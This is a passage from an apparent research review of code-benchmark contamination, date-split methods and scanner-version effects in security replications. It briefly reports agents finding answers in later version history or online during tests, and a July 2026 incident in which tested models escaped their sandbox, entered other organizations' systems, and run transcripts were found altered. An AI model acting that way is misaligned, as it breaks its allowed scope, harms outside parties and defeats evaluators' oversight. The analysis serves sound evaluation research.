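### Source documents, published studies and later training

Documents related to a task, such as release notes, can reveal its answer even if the task never enters the training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from Django. The hidden tests for one task require a parameter called edit_only, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning on the task mentioned that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1 or 4.2. OpenAI traces this knowledge to Django's release notes. Knowing the release notes is useful and legitimate in ordinary programming, but in this test it gave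 the model a detail it was supposed to manage without.

Research data can end up in a model's training data in the same way as any other public file. Every file in BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tests, contains a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the files and remove them from training data. As Roberts and colleagues recount, parts of BIG-bench still ended up in GPT-4's training data. A canary string works only if developers look for it, and it doesn't help when someone copies a task without the string.

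Belozerov and colleagues suspected that their old ChatGPT conversations had entered training data this way when newer models found more flaws in them. The BIG-bench case shows that research files do reach training data, but only the model's developer can check whether these conversations did.

Published results can also reveal solutions to the tasks. Teams that submit scores to the SWE-bench leaderboard often publish their agents' patches and full working logs, and *What's in a Benchmark?* lists several studies that analysed them. A model trained later could therefore learn from both the original fix and other models' successful attempts at the same task.

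Developers also train on benchmark-like tasks deliberately. Badertdinov and colleagues released more than 21,000 SWE-rebench tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the test results. The release includes the 294 tasks in their benchmark, so a developer who trained on all of it would be training on the benchmark itself. To limit this problem, the SWE-rebench leaderboard marks any result that includes tasks older than the model's release. Even a developer who left out the 294 tasks would be giving the model a lot of practice on similar ones.

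This kind of practice usually happens in post-training. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training included a small amount of data from after its cutoff. Roberts and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may have seen more, because its pass rate still rose slightly with GitHub mentions after the cutoff. The odds ratio was 1.014, with an interval of 0.998 to 1.030, so chance could also explain the relationship.

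### SWE-bench Verified in 2026

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended that other developers do the same. It cited faulty tests and contamination.

OpenAI examined 138 tasks that o3 failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each task. It found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests require a specific function name that isn't in the task description, so they reject correct solutions that use a different name. Others check for features that aren't in the description.

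To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the official fix and the tests, and tried different ways to get the models to reveal what they remembered. A separate judge model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models could reproduce the official fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote the correct new condition after seeing a short piece of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Given only the task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the code change, including line numbers.

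OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model could recall, so the exercise shows that contamination exists but not how much it raises scores. The published examples don't establish OpenAI's broader conclusion that higher scores no longer reflect meaningful progress in real software development. Some of the improvement could still be real, but the benchmark can't separate it from gains due to contamination.

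The top score was 80.9% at the time of OpenAI's announcement, and *Beyond Passing Tests* reports 97.00% as of 1 September 2026. The later figure looks suspicious because OpenAI's audit found about 82 faulty tasks, which OpenAI described as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. A system that scores 97% on all 500 tasks fails only 15, so it must pass at least about 67 of the faulty ones. It may have guessed some of the undocumented names and features, but training on the fixes would make passing them much easier.

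*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence from newer models. Human experts showed each model a task's ID and parts of the issue, then checked whether its answers contained details they hadn't yet revealed. Every model showed signs of recall on more than 65% of the tasks. This figure includes cases where the model only named the right file or function, which it could sometimes have guessed. The models recalled parts of the patch or tests for more than 18% of tasks.

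The researchers then disguised the repositories by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, reordering the code within files, and rewriting the code near the bug without changing what it did. The bug and the tests stayed the same.

| Model | Original repositories | Disguised repositories |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
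| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

The Gemini model's score fell the most, but the researchers tested it only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall. For the other three models, they also tested each change separately. Renaming alone lowered the scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2. Agents also took much longer to find the right code. In one Django task, an agent took 37 actions in the original repository and 217 in the disguised one, but submitted the same patch in both.

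The disguise might simply have made the tasks harder. To check this, Chen, Yang and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 SWE-rebench tasks created after the model's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. This supports their view that familiarity had raised the original scores, but a fall in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified would have been only four or five tasks, and random variation could mask a drop that small. The experiment also can't distinguish memory of a particular fix from broad knowledge of Django, because renaming everything makes both less useful.

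Evaluators have responded in different ways. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, where it publishes its own test results. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), Anthropic screened the tasks for signs of memorization before it released Claude Opus 4.7 and left the suspicious ones out of its headline scores.

OpenAI switched to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark of the same type. OpenAI's questioning method found fewer and milder signs of contamination there, and no model produced a complete fix word for word. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) later repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks, and the best systems now solve almost all the remaining tasks. The revision doesn't rule out memorization, because the repositories and their fixes are older than the models.

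Public fixes don't always leave visible traces in a model's answers. *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark of bugs in distributed systems, compared 204 successful patches with the official fixes. Forty-four had no line in common with the official fix. Of the remaining patches, 155 could be analysed in detail, and none was an exact copy. *SWE Atlas* reached a similar conclusion about its own tasks. These checks are good at catching a model that recites a fix, but can miss one that remembers where the bug is and writes its own repair. *BenchChecker* (2026) notes that even a model that has memorized a patch won't apply it correctly if it looks for the bug in the wrong place.

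### Answers found during the test

An agent that hasn't memorized a fix may still find it while working. A SWE-bench task starts from an old version of a project, but the project's version history may also contain later changes, including the official fix, which an agent can read with an ordinary command. Configuration files and material left over from setting up the test can also contain answers. Angulo and colleagues cite evidence that scores fall when evaluators block access to the later history.

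An agent with internet access can search for the benchmark or the original discussion of the bug, even if both are newer than the model. Reruns of old studies are particularly prone to contamination because their tasks and answers have often been public for years.

Evaluators can close these routes by controlling the test environment. Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes all version history from after the original issue. Blocking network access isn't always practical, though. *SWE Atlas* had to allow internet access because the software that ran its agents in the cloud required it.

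The same model could copy a fix in one run and solve the task unaided in another, so a benchmark's creators can't certify that every future score will be free of copied fixes. Angulo and colleagues therefore recommend reading the agent's log for searches and commands that reveal the answer.

Even the log may be unreliable if an agent breaks out of the test environment. In July 2026, models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and entered other organizations' systems. Accounts differ on whether the break-in gave them access to the answers. Investigators found that the transcripts of the runs had been altered, so evaluators also need a separate record of what enters and leaves the test environment.

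## Whether a lower score after the training cutoff shows contamination

A date split is cheap, since it needs only a model's scores, the dates of the tasks and a stated cutoff. It is also a common basis for claims of contamination in code studies. Lang and colleagues relied on one when they linked GPT-4o's lower Java score on newer LeetCode tasks to its training data, and Jain and colleagues designed LiveCodeBench around the method. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

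1. The model could have memorized tasks published before its cutoff.
2. It could not have memorized tasks published after its cutoff.
3. The old and new tasks are otherwise alike, so a model that had memorized nothing would do equally well on both.
4. Therefore, the gap between the two scores measures memorization.

### How much exposure raises a score

Researchers can test the effect of memorization by contaminating a model on purpose. In *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025), the language models LLaMA and StarCoder scored 5.62% to 21.82% higher at code generation after training on the test tasks together with their answers. Smaller pre-trained models did not improve significantly. The scores measured how closely the code resembled a reference answer, so they don't show how many more programs would have passed their tests.

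The number of copies of a task in the training data greatly affects how much the score rises. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, reanalysed results from Hubble, a set of models trained from scratch in pairs. Both models in a pair had the same training data, except that one model's data also included quiz questions with their answers. A single copy of a question raised accuracy by about 1 point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40. The questions tested general knowledge and common sense, not code, but the results show that a task can be in the training data and barely affect the score.

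### Whether the newer tasks were really unseen

A model may know about events after its stated training cutoff. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that developers don't publish these dates to help testers separate training data from test data, and that a model's knowledge may run a few months past them. Post-training can add even later material. *ECP-Bench* (2026), a benchmark about promoting films and other entertainment, uses only material from 1 January 2026 onwards, and the latest stated cutoff among its models is December 2025. Those dates don't justify the paper's conclusion that no model could have memorized the material.

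Some developers don't give a training cutoff, so researchers estimate one. *LLMLagBench* found no official cutoff for the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. When asked for its cutoff, the model's answer was September 2023, but its answers to questions about dated events suggested July 2024. *ORQA* (2026), a benchmark of professional knowledge, estimates missing cutoffs from release dates.

Published lists of training cutoffs also disagree. GPT-5.4's cutoff is June 2025 in *ORQA* and August 2025 in Zhang and Stadie, so a task from July 2025 would fall after the cutoff in the first study and before it in the second. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, *ORQA* gives March 2025 and *ECP-Bench* gives January.

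The dates of the tasks can be just as uncertain. *ORQA* tried to date the sources of 480 questions. Only 86 had a date in their web address. It gave another 133 a default date for the whole website and had to leave out the remaining 261.

A wrong cutoff usually makes a contaminated model look less contaminated than it is. Suppose memorization adds 10 points to a model's score on tasks it has seen, and an evaluator collects new tasks from the eight months after the stated cutoff. If training continued for two of those months, the model has seen a quarter of the new tasks. Its score on them rises by 2.5 points, and the measured gap shrinks from 10 points to 7.5. An evaluator can avoid this by taking old tasks from before the stated cutoff and new tasks from after the model's release.

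Evaluators can also measure the cutoff. For *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. They plot a model's accuracy by month and look for where it settles at a lower level. Their method can represent a gradual decline over several months, which a single cutoff date can't. However, the financial news and GitHub code in a model's training data may end in different months, so evaluators of coding tools would need similar questions about software.

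### Whether old and new tasks are otherwise alike

Contest problems can become harder over the years, which would lower the score on newer tasks even without contamination. A model may also have a legitimate advantage on tasks from around its cutoff, because its general knowledge is still up to date for that period. Zhang and Stadie divide a score into skill, recency (this legitimate advantage) and leakage (the part that comes from memorized answers).

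The researchers tested five leading models on questions the models could not have memorized, to find out whether recency alone could produce a drop in score. The questions came from ForecastBench, a collection of yes-or-no questions about future events, such as whether a country will enter a recession by a certain date. Each model received only questions whose answers became known at least 30 days after its stated training cutoff. The researchers used squared error to measure how much closer each model's forecast came to the outcome than a human crowd's forecast did. They then split each model's questions into an earlier and a later half.

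Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, with gaps of 0.044 to 0.061 in average squared error. A forecaster who always answers 50% has an average squared error of 0.25. An evaluator using the usual check would have concluded that all four were contaminated. The exception was MiniMax-M3, which had the latest cutoff and therefore the shortest span of questions. When the researchers limited all five models to that span, every gap became small and insignificant. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008. The size of the gap apparently depended on how much time the questions covered.

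This second result is weaker evidence that the stated cutoffs were right than Zhang and Stadie suggest. The shared span began in March 2026. If GPT-5.5 had trained on data from January 2026, a month after its stated cutoff, the restriction would still have removed the affected questions and shrunk the gap. Recency is still the simpler explanation, because the alternative requires several companies to have stated cutoffs earlier than the real ones. A change in the mix of questions could also have contributed.

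This experiment tested forecasting, and predicting an election is harder with old news. Recency probably matters less for self-contained programming contest problems, because a task like sorting a list doesn't depend on recent information. It could matter more for repairs to current software, where a model may not know the latest version of a library. If contamination didn't cause a drop in scores on contest problems, a change in difficulty is a more likely cause than recency.

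### Why scores alone can't measure memorization

Zhang and Stadie express the problem in one equation:

$$m(x,g) = m_0(x,g) - L(x,g)$$

Here *m* is the observed error rate, *x* is the difficulty of the task, and *g* is the time from the cutoff to the task's date, which is negative for older tasks. The term *m*₀ is the error rate the model would have with only legitimate knowledge, and *L* is the reduction due to memorized answers. For tasks after the cutoff, *L* is zero, so the evaluator observes *m*₀ directly. For older tasks, the evaluator observes only *m*₀ − *L*.

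Suppose a model passes 60% of the old tasks. Leakage could account for none of those 60 points, if the model solved every task it passed without memorized answers, or for all of them, if it couldn't have solved any that way. Every value in between fits the scores equally well. Adding more tasks would make the 60% more precise but wouldn't narrow this range.

The upper end of this range is implausible if the model also passes 45% of tasks it has never seen. But to rule it out, the evaluator has to assume that the old tasks are no harder than the new ones, which can't be determined from the scores alone. Under that assumption, the model should pass at least 45% of the old tasks without leakage, so leakage can account for at most 15 points. To narrow the range further, the evaluator would need to know how much easier the old tasks are.

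Memorization also helps more on some tasks than on others. Zhang and Stadie model this for code by supposing that a model reproduces a memorized solution with probability *w* and otherwise solves the task honestly with probability *p*₀. Its pass rate is then

$$p = (1-w)\,p_0 + w$$

and memorization adds *w*(1 − *p*₀). If *w* is 0.3, a task that the model would solve 90% of the time rises to 93%, while one that it would solve 10% of the time rises to 37%. A benchmark of easy tasks can therefore show almost no drop even if the model has memorized many of them. The formula may exaggerate the effect on the hardest tasks, though. In an experiment with forecasting questions, the researchers found that models made less use of leaked answers when the questions were very hard.

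### Subtracting the change in a control model

A control model is a second model that could not have memorized either set of tasks. Its score can still fall if the newer tasks are harder, so its drop gives an estimate of how much the tested model would have fallen without contamination. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Here is an invented example:

| | Old tasks | New tasks | Drop |
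|---|---|---|---|
| Tested model | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Control model | 50% | 42% | 8 points |
| Difference | | | 7 points |

If both models' scores would have changed by the same amount without leakage, the change in tasks accounts for 8 of the 15 points and leakage for the other 7. The tested model's score on the old tasks, corrected for leakage, would be 53%. The control doesn't have to be as good as the tested model, but its score has to respond in the same way to the change in tasks.

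That assumption often fails when the control is much weaker. A model that passes 6% of the old tasks can't fall by 8 points, however much harder the new ones are. A moderately weak control can also mislead. The control in the example lost 16% of its original score. A weaker control that lost the same proportion might fall only 4 points, from 25% to 21%, which would raise the estimate of leakage from 7 points to 11. If difficulty reduces every model's score by the same proportion, the correct estimate is about 6.4 points with either control.

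Zhang and Stadie encountered this problem on LiveCodeBench. They tried an early version of GPT-4 as a control for GPT-4o because the earlier model's training data ended before any of the benchmark's problems appeared. The comparison put GPT-4o's leakage at 14.5 to 16.8 points. But the two models' scores were only weakly correlated from quarter to quarter (at most 0.39), so the researchers rejected the estimate.

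The same problem affects Lang and colleagues' comparison between programming languages. GPT-4o's scores in Haskell and OCaml stayed flat, but they were low throughout, so they had less room to fall than its Java score. The comparison still supports contamination, but less strongly than it would if the model had started with similar scores in all the languages.

A control that has memorized some of the old tasks causes the opposite error. If 3 of the control's 8 points came from memorization, the tasks account for only 5 points, and the tested model's leakage is 10 points instead of 7.

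Evaluators can partly check a control by comparing it with the tested model on tasks that are new to both. If one model's score falls faster on those tasks, the two would not have changed alike without contamination. Evaluators can also use several controls and treat a large spread between the resulting estimates as a warning. Before calculating any results, Zhang and Stadie chose GPT-5 as the control for their forecasting questions because its performance on newer questions best matched that of their main target. After they subtracted GPT-5's change, none of the five models they tested showed significant leakage. When they used the much older GPT-3.5 instead, their leakage estimate for Qwen3.5 rose from 0.020 to 0.055, although neither figure was significant.

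These results don't prove that the five models were uncontaminated, because the test could reliably detect leakage only if it was at least about 0.05 to 0.10, depending on the model.

### Looking for a jump at the cutoff

Task difficulty and recency usually change gradually, but memorization should stop at the training cutoff. An evaluator can therefore compare scores on tasks from just before and just after the cutoff and look for a sudden drop. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, works best if the evaluator repeats the comparison at other dates, because a drop that appears at several of them probably has a cause other than contamination.

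Zhang and Stadie added control models to this method and analysed 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. They compared each model's pass rates in the 160 days before and after its cutoff, then subtracted the change in the control models, which had 2025 cutoffs. The controls may have trained on the problems too, but their exposure shouldn't change suddenly at the tested model's cutoff. They used published results for the first two models below and generated new solutions for the other four.

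| Model | Cutoff used | Extra drop at the cutoff | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | October 2023 | 9.0 points | excludes zero |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 9.5 points | excludes zero |
| GPT-5 mini | May 2024 | 0.5 points | −5.8 to 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | July 2024 | 5.1 points | −1.3 to 11.5 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | −11.9 points | −18.5 to −5.1 |
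| Kimi K2, September 2025 version | December 2024 | −0.2 points | −7.8 to 7.5 |

The evidence of contamination is strong for GPT-4o. Its score dropped at its own cutoff but at none of the five other dates compared. The drop was about the same size with either control and when the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had a significant drop only at its own cutoff, but adjusting for difficulty reduced it to 7.9 points, with an interval that just included zero.

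DeepSeek-V3's result is inconclusive because its interval includes zero, and the model showed larger, significant drops of 7.9 and 10.3 points when the researchers placed the cutoff in April and May 2024. They suggest that the model had seen many solutions from that spring, without a sharp end in July. The July date may also be wrong for contest solutions, which DeepSeek could have stopped collecting earlier. The researchers describe the date as documented, but *LLMLagBench* found no official date and inferred July from the model's knowledge of events. Even if the date is correct, solutions to the most recent contests may not have been online long enough for developers to collect many, which would make the drop less sharp.

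By the paper's formula, GPT-5's negative figure means that GPT-5 held up better on the newer problems than the controls did, although the accompanying explanation describes the reverse. Under either reading, the figure can't mean negative memorization. GPT-5 and its controls changed differently, so comparing them can't show whether GPT-5 was contaminated.

The method needs many tasks to produce narrow intervals. With about 200 tasks on each side of the cutoff, the intervals for the four newly tested models extend 6 to 8 points in either direction, so the 7 points of leakage in the invented example would be hard to distinguish from chance.

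A drop at the cutoff is better evidence that contamination exists than of how much it raised the score. To test this kind of evidence, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same text, including invented news articles about forecasting questions, but only one copy's articles gave the outcomes. The drop at the cutoff was 0.052 for the copy that had seen the outcomes and an insignificant 0.012 for the other. But when the two copies were compared directly on the planted questions, the benefit of seeing the outcomes was only 0.024. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the first copy had learned to favour "no" in general, which hurt its forecasts on later questions and made the drop larger.

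The estimate from tasks near the cutoff is also hard to extend to older ones. When the researchers tried this for the same version of GPT-4o, the correction ranged from −10.5 to 17.2 points, depending on the curve they fitted and the period they used. They therefore reported the drop at the cutoff but didn't correct the model's overall score.

The method also needs an accurate cutoff date. On the forecasting questions, GPT-5.5 had a jump of 0.078 at its stated cutoff of December 2025, compared with forecasts that related models had made before the outcomes were known. Moving the assumed cutoff one month later reduced the jump to 0.037, and moving it two months later reduced it to 0.005. If OpenAI had published a date two months too late, the researchers would have missed the jump. The finding for GPT-5.5 isn't certain either, because only 60 questions came from before the cutoff and the same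 test gave a smaller but significant jump of 0.030 at an unrelated date in April 2026.

### Why a steady score doesn't prove a model is clean

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026), in *Test of Time*, showed that rewording tasks can remove the drop in scores after the training cutoff. They took 400 LiveCodeBench problems from May 2023 to March 2024 and had OpenAI's o4-mini rewrite the descriptions so that the same solutions still worked. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had both shown the drop on the original problems, but neither showed a clear drop on the reworded ones.

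The rewording couldn't have changed what was in the training data, so a steady score is compatible with contamination. If the original scores had fallen only because the newer problems required harder algorithms, the drop should have remained after the rewording. Its disappearance suggests that the models had been recognizing the older problems from their wording. But o4-mini may have made the newer problems easier by explaining them more clearly.

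Rewording doesn't always have such a strong effect. The researchers also tested three models on multiple-choice questions about events reported on Wikipedia. After rewording, GPT-3.5's drop shrank from 2.65 points to 0.62, and GPT-4's drop of 1.04 points became a gain of 2.81. But GPT-4o mini's drop only shrank from 7.59 points to 4.99. A model can often still recall a fact when the question is reworded, but it may have more trouble retrieving a memorized program from an unfamiliar description.

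Whether scores drop after the cutoff also depends on the type of question. Zhang, Dev and colleagues had o4-mini write 1,643 multi-step problems based on preprints in mathematics and physics, and gave them to eight models. Scores were on average 2.19 points higher after the cutoff than before it. The researchers then turned the abstracts of such papers into fill-in-the-blank questions. On one set, three older models scored 3.5 to 5.3 points lower after their cutoffs. On another set, three newer models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower, which could be chance because there were only about 2,000 blanks. Having read an abstract helps a model fill in a missing word, but it may not help with a calculation in several steps. The lack of a drop on the multi-step problems is therefore less surprising than the LiveCodeBench result.

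The researchers used OLMo 2, a model with public training data, to check a case where exposure was certain. They chose 40 papers from that data and estimated which documents in a sample of 10,000 training documents had most influenced the model's answers. The source paper ranked first 77.5% of the time for fill-in-the-blank questions, but only 17.5% of the time for the multi-step problems. Although the model had trained on all 40 papers, its answers to the multi-step problems rarely depended on them. The sample is small, and the researchers explicitly reject the conclusion that a model is free of contamination if its score does not drop after the training cutoff.

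Exposure and a higher score are therefore separate findings. If rewording prevents a model from using a memorized solution, its score on the reworded task may fairly measure its skill even though the original was in its training data. Similarly, in Zhang and Stadie's model, rewriting a question lowers *w* and so reduces the inflation.

Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested for contamination in *InteractBench* and found no sharp drop. Their benchmark consists of 322 contest problems in which a program has to discover hidden information by sending queries to a judge. For each year, they calculated the average score of each of six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on all problems from that year or later, and saw only gradual changes.

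This calculation would make even a sharp drop look gradual. Suppose a benchmark has the same number of problems from every year from 2019 to 2025, and a model passes 60% of those published up to the end of 2023 and 45% of those published later. Its average for all problems since 2019 is 55.7%. As the starting year moves forward, the average becomes 55.0%, 54.0%, 52.5%, 50.0% and finally 45.0% for problems since 2024. The average never falls by more than 5 points at a time, even though the pass rate fell by 15 points all at once.

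Li, Shen and colleagues also divided the problems by calendar year instead of at each model's cutoff, so a drop in the middle of a year would be even harder to see. They conclude only that the smooth curves suggest no single sharp boundary in time drives the scores. The results don't rule out that the models had memorized some of the older problems. A stronger test would split the problems at each model's own cutoff and subtract the change in a control model, but 322 problems spread over many years may leave too few after the cutoff for a clear answer.

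## Changes in the scanners, tests and libraries used to judge code

The same generated code can get a different score when the scanner, tests, libraries or judge model changes. When researchers repeated a security test of GitHub Copilot, several of these changed at once, which makes the result hard to interpret.

### The Copilot replication

Pearce et al. (2022) tested whether Copilot suggests insecure code by having it complete short unfinished programs in which a programmer could easily introduce a particular security flaw. In Python, 36.54% of its suggestions were vulnerable. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) repeated the Python part on a later release of Copilot and found that 27.25% of suggestions were vulnerable.

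The 29 scenarios cover 12 kinds of flaw from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue. One kind is SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the program runs them. CodeQL, GitHub's static scanner, checked the suggestions for 17 scenarios using a set of queries that each describe a pattern of insecure code. People checked the suggestions for the other 12 by reading the code.

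Copilot was only one of the things that differed between the two studies.

| | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | Technical preview, version not recorded | 1.77.9225 |
| CodeQL | 2.5.7 | 2.12.4 |
| Queries for four scenarios | Custom | Substitutes, because the custom ones no longer worked |
| Judges for 12 scenarios | The original researchers | Two of the replication's authors |
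| What counted as a duplicate | The same sequence of code symbols | The same structure, even with different names or comments |
| Suggestions, according to the replication's discussion | 550 | 447 |

The rule for duplicates can greatly change the share of suggestions counted as vulnerable. Suppose Copilot returns ten suggestions, of which six are the same insecure program with different variable names and four are distinct safe programs. The original rule keeps all ten, so 60% are vulnerable, while the stricter rule keeps only one copy of the insecure program, so one in five, or 20%, is vulnerable. If the repeated program were safe and the other four insecure, the stricter rule would raise the rate.

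The replication's abstract puts the share of vulnerable suggestions at 36.54% in the original study and 27.25% in the replication, but its introduction gives 35.35% and 25.06%. The results table supports the abstract, with rows that add up to 209 vulnerable suggestions out of 572 in the original study and 112 out of 411 in the replication. The introduction probably uses a different total for the replication, since dividing 112 by the 447 suggestions in the discussion gives 25.06%. The published counts don't explain the 35.35%.

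All these percentages pool suggestions across scenarios, so a scenario with more suggestions counts for more. One scenario, about changing a user's email address, had 10 valid suggestions in the original study and 32 in the replication, 19 of them vulnerable. If every scenario counts equally, the average vulnerable share falls from 39.6% to 20.9%, twice the pooled drop.

The share fell in 19 scenarios, rose in nine and stayed the same in one. Some of the changes were large in both directions.

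| Scenario | Vulnerable, original | Vulnerable, replication |
|---|---|---|
| 89-0: unsubscribe an email address (SQL injection) | 8 of 12 | 0 of 16 |
| 522-0: store a password | 18 of 20 | 0 of 10 |
| 89-1: record a share purchase (SQL injection) | 12 of 25 | 19 of 27 |
| 502-1: read data sent by a user in the YAML format | 5 of 19 | 17 of 22 |

### Where the drop came from

The same table of results shows how much of the drop occurred where the method of judging had changed.

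| How the suggestions were judged | Scenarios | Pooled rate | Average over scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL, without substitute queries | 13 | 30.8% → 34.3% | 31.4% → 29.0% |
| CodeQL, with substitute queries | 4 | 27.4% → 0% | 39.8% → 0% |
| By hand, password storage | 3 | 65.6% → 6.5% | 66.3% → 4.0% |
| By hand, other flaws | 9 | 38.9% → 36.5% | 42.6% → 24.0% |

The vulnerable suggestions disappeared in the four scenarios where CodeQL used substitute queries, but there was little overall change in the others. Majdinasab and colleagues name the new CodeQL version as one reason. But either that or Copilot's new filter could have produced this result, since GitHub announced in February 2023 that Copilot now filtered out common insecure patterns, including the two kinds of flaw in these four scenarios.

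The password scenarios have a similar problem. According to the replication, the flaw is storing passwords with a weak hash, a scrambling function that attackers can defeat, but its two raters deliberately ignored the strength of the hashing algorithm. In one scenario, they also marked suggestions with errors as not vulnerable. Some of the improvement may still be real, since they report that Copilot's top suggestions used more secure hashing than before.

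Without these seven scenarios, the pooled rate rises only from 34.0% to 34.9%, although the average over scenarios still falls from 36.0% to 26.9%. Most of that fall comes from the other scenarios judged by hand, where the raters had changed and some samples were tiny, including one scenario with only a single valid suggestion left.

Removing duplicates hardly affects Copilot's first suggestion for each scenario, so first suggestions provide another check. The number of scenarios with a vulnerable first suggestion fell from 11 to 5 out of 29. Excluding the seven scenarios where the judging was doubtful, it fell only from 6 to 5 out of 22.

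The replication is strong evidence that the later Copilot still suggested vulnerable Python code, but it does not establish that Copilot had become safer overall. A real change is most likely in scenarios such as 89-0 and 502-1, where the rate of vulnerable suggestions changed greatly and CodeQL used no substitute query. The rates in those two scenarios moved in opposite directions. Even there, the newer model could have been trained on the scenarios, about half of which came from CodeQL's own public examples. Isolating the scanner's effect would have required running the new CodeQL on the original suggestions.

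### What a scanner update can do

GitHub regularly adds queries to CodeQL and changes existing ones. GitHub's *CodeQL 2.12.1 (2023-01-23)* (2023) lists 23 new security queries, for a total of 384 in the default set. The total reaches 491 in *CodeQL 2.24.1 (2026-02-05)* (2026). The 2023 release also improved two queries for C and C++ so that they find more results. It introduced a bug that could occasionally make the analysis wrong, which GitHub fixed in the next version, according to its *CodeQL documentation*.

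An update can also reduce the number of findings. In one release, GitHub added ways to detect SQL injection in C# but stopped treating one JavaScript pattern as a flaw. These changes don't involve Python, so they don't explain the Copilot figures.

In *Stack Overflow Meets Replication*, Jallow and Bugiel (2025) repeated *A Study of C/C++ Code Weaknesses on Stack Overflow* (2022), which had used the scanner Cppcheck on code posted to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They ran two versions of Cppcheck on two versions of the data. The table gives the number of snippets with at least one weakness and, in brackets, their share of all snippets of five lines or more.

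| Scanner | Data from 2018 | Data from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Cppcheck 1.86 | 16,533 (2.3%) | 20,450 (2.2%) |
| Cppcheck 2.13 | 24,699 (3.4%) | 30,254 (3.2%) |

The newer scanner flagged 49% more snippets than the old one on the same 2018 data. Adding four more years of data increased the number of flagged snippets by only 24% with the old scanner and 22% with the new one.

Jallow and Bugiel describe a 157.5% increase over the 11,748 flagged snippets reported in the original paper. Of the 18,506 additional snippets, 4,785 appeared when they rebuilt the original method, 8,166 when they upgraded the scanner, and only 5,555 when they switched to newer data. In their counts, the flagged share was slightly lower in 2022 than in 2018 with either scanner, which doesn't support their conclusion that Stack Overflow now contains proportionally more vulnerable snippets.

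The researchers acknowledge that the old scanner would have isolated the change in the data better. They chose the new one because anyone doing the study later would have used it. Their results therefore show what a later researcher would have found, but not how the code on the site had changed.

Even rebuilding the original study's method was difficult, because its paper didn't specify the Cppcheck version. Jallow and Bugiel tried 15 versions before settling on 1.86, which flagged 11,142 of the 11,235 answers on the original list. They also had to drop Guesslang, which identifies the programming language of a piece of code. The version used in the original study was no longer available, and the newest version accepted about half as many answers on the same data.

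### When the code itself changes later

Code on a public site can also change after researchers have collected it. Jallow and Bugiel give the example of a snippet from January 2013 with three weaknesses. Nobody had edited it by December 2018, so the original study correctly recorded it as insecure and never revised. By July 2020, an edit had fixed two of the three weaknesses.

Four of six security studies gave significantly different results when repeated with newer data. Edits and new posts explain more of the difference in some studies than in others. The replication of a study of Python code first reproduced the original numbers on the old data. With newer data, the share of questions that had at least one insecure answer fell from 18.1% to 4.9%. The detector was the same, so the data must account for the change. However, the number of snippets fell by more than half while the number of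 answers rose by 61%, which suggests that the selection of code had changed as well.

The evidence is weaker for DICOS, which looks for insecure snippets in edit histories. The share of its warnings that were correct apparently fell from 91% to 11%, which Jallow and Bugiel attribute to changes in the code on the site. But when they ran the published tool, with its bugs fixed, on the original data, it flagged 26,550 posts instead of the reported 12,458, so something other than the age of the data had already changed the results.

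The findings of two studies of encryption in Java code were less outdated. Of 2,370 snippets from 2016 that could be traced, only nine had changed from insecure to secure by 2023. Jallow and Bugiel couldn't classify newer snippets without the original software, so this result doesn't cover them.

An AI model's output stays the same as long as researchers keep their own copy. If they keep only links to public repositories, the code may be different when someone looks again.

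### Libraries that drop old functions

Stored code can stop working because the libraries it uses have changed, as with the pandas append() call. *GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 328 Python problems about documented changes in 26 popular libraries, using versions released between 2014 and 2023. Each problem names a library version, and the tests run with exactly that version installed.

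One problem uses version 3.0 of Flask, a framework for building websites. Claude 3.7 Sonnet customized the program's data output with a method that was deprecated in version 2.2 and removed in 3.0, so the program crashed. Gemini 2.5 Pro used the new method and passed. The most common changes in the benchmark are smaller, such as a renamed function parameter.

Most of the leading models in the main comparison, which date from 2024 and 2025, solved 48% to 51% of the problems in a single attempt. Gemini 3 Flash, which Misra and colleagues added later, solved 55.2%. Giving models the relevant documentation helped, but the best model still solved only 59.4%.

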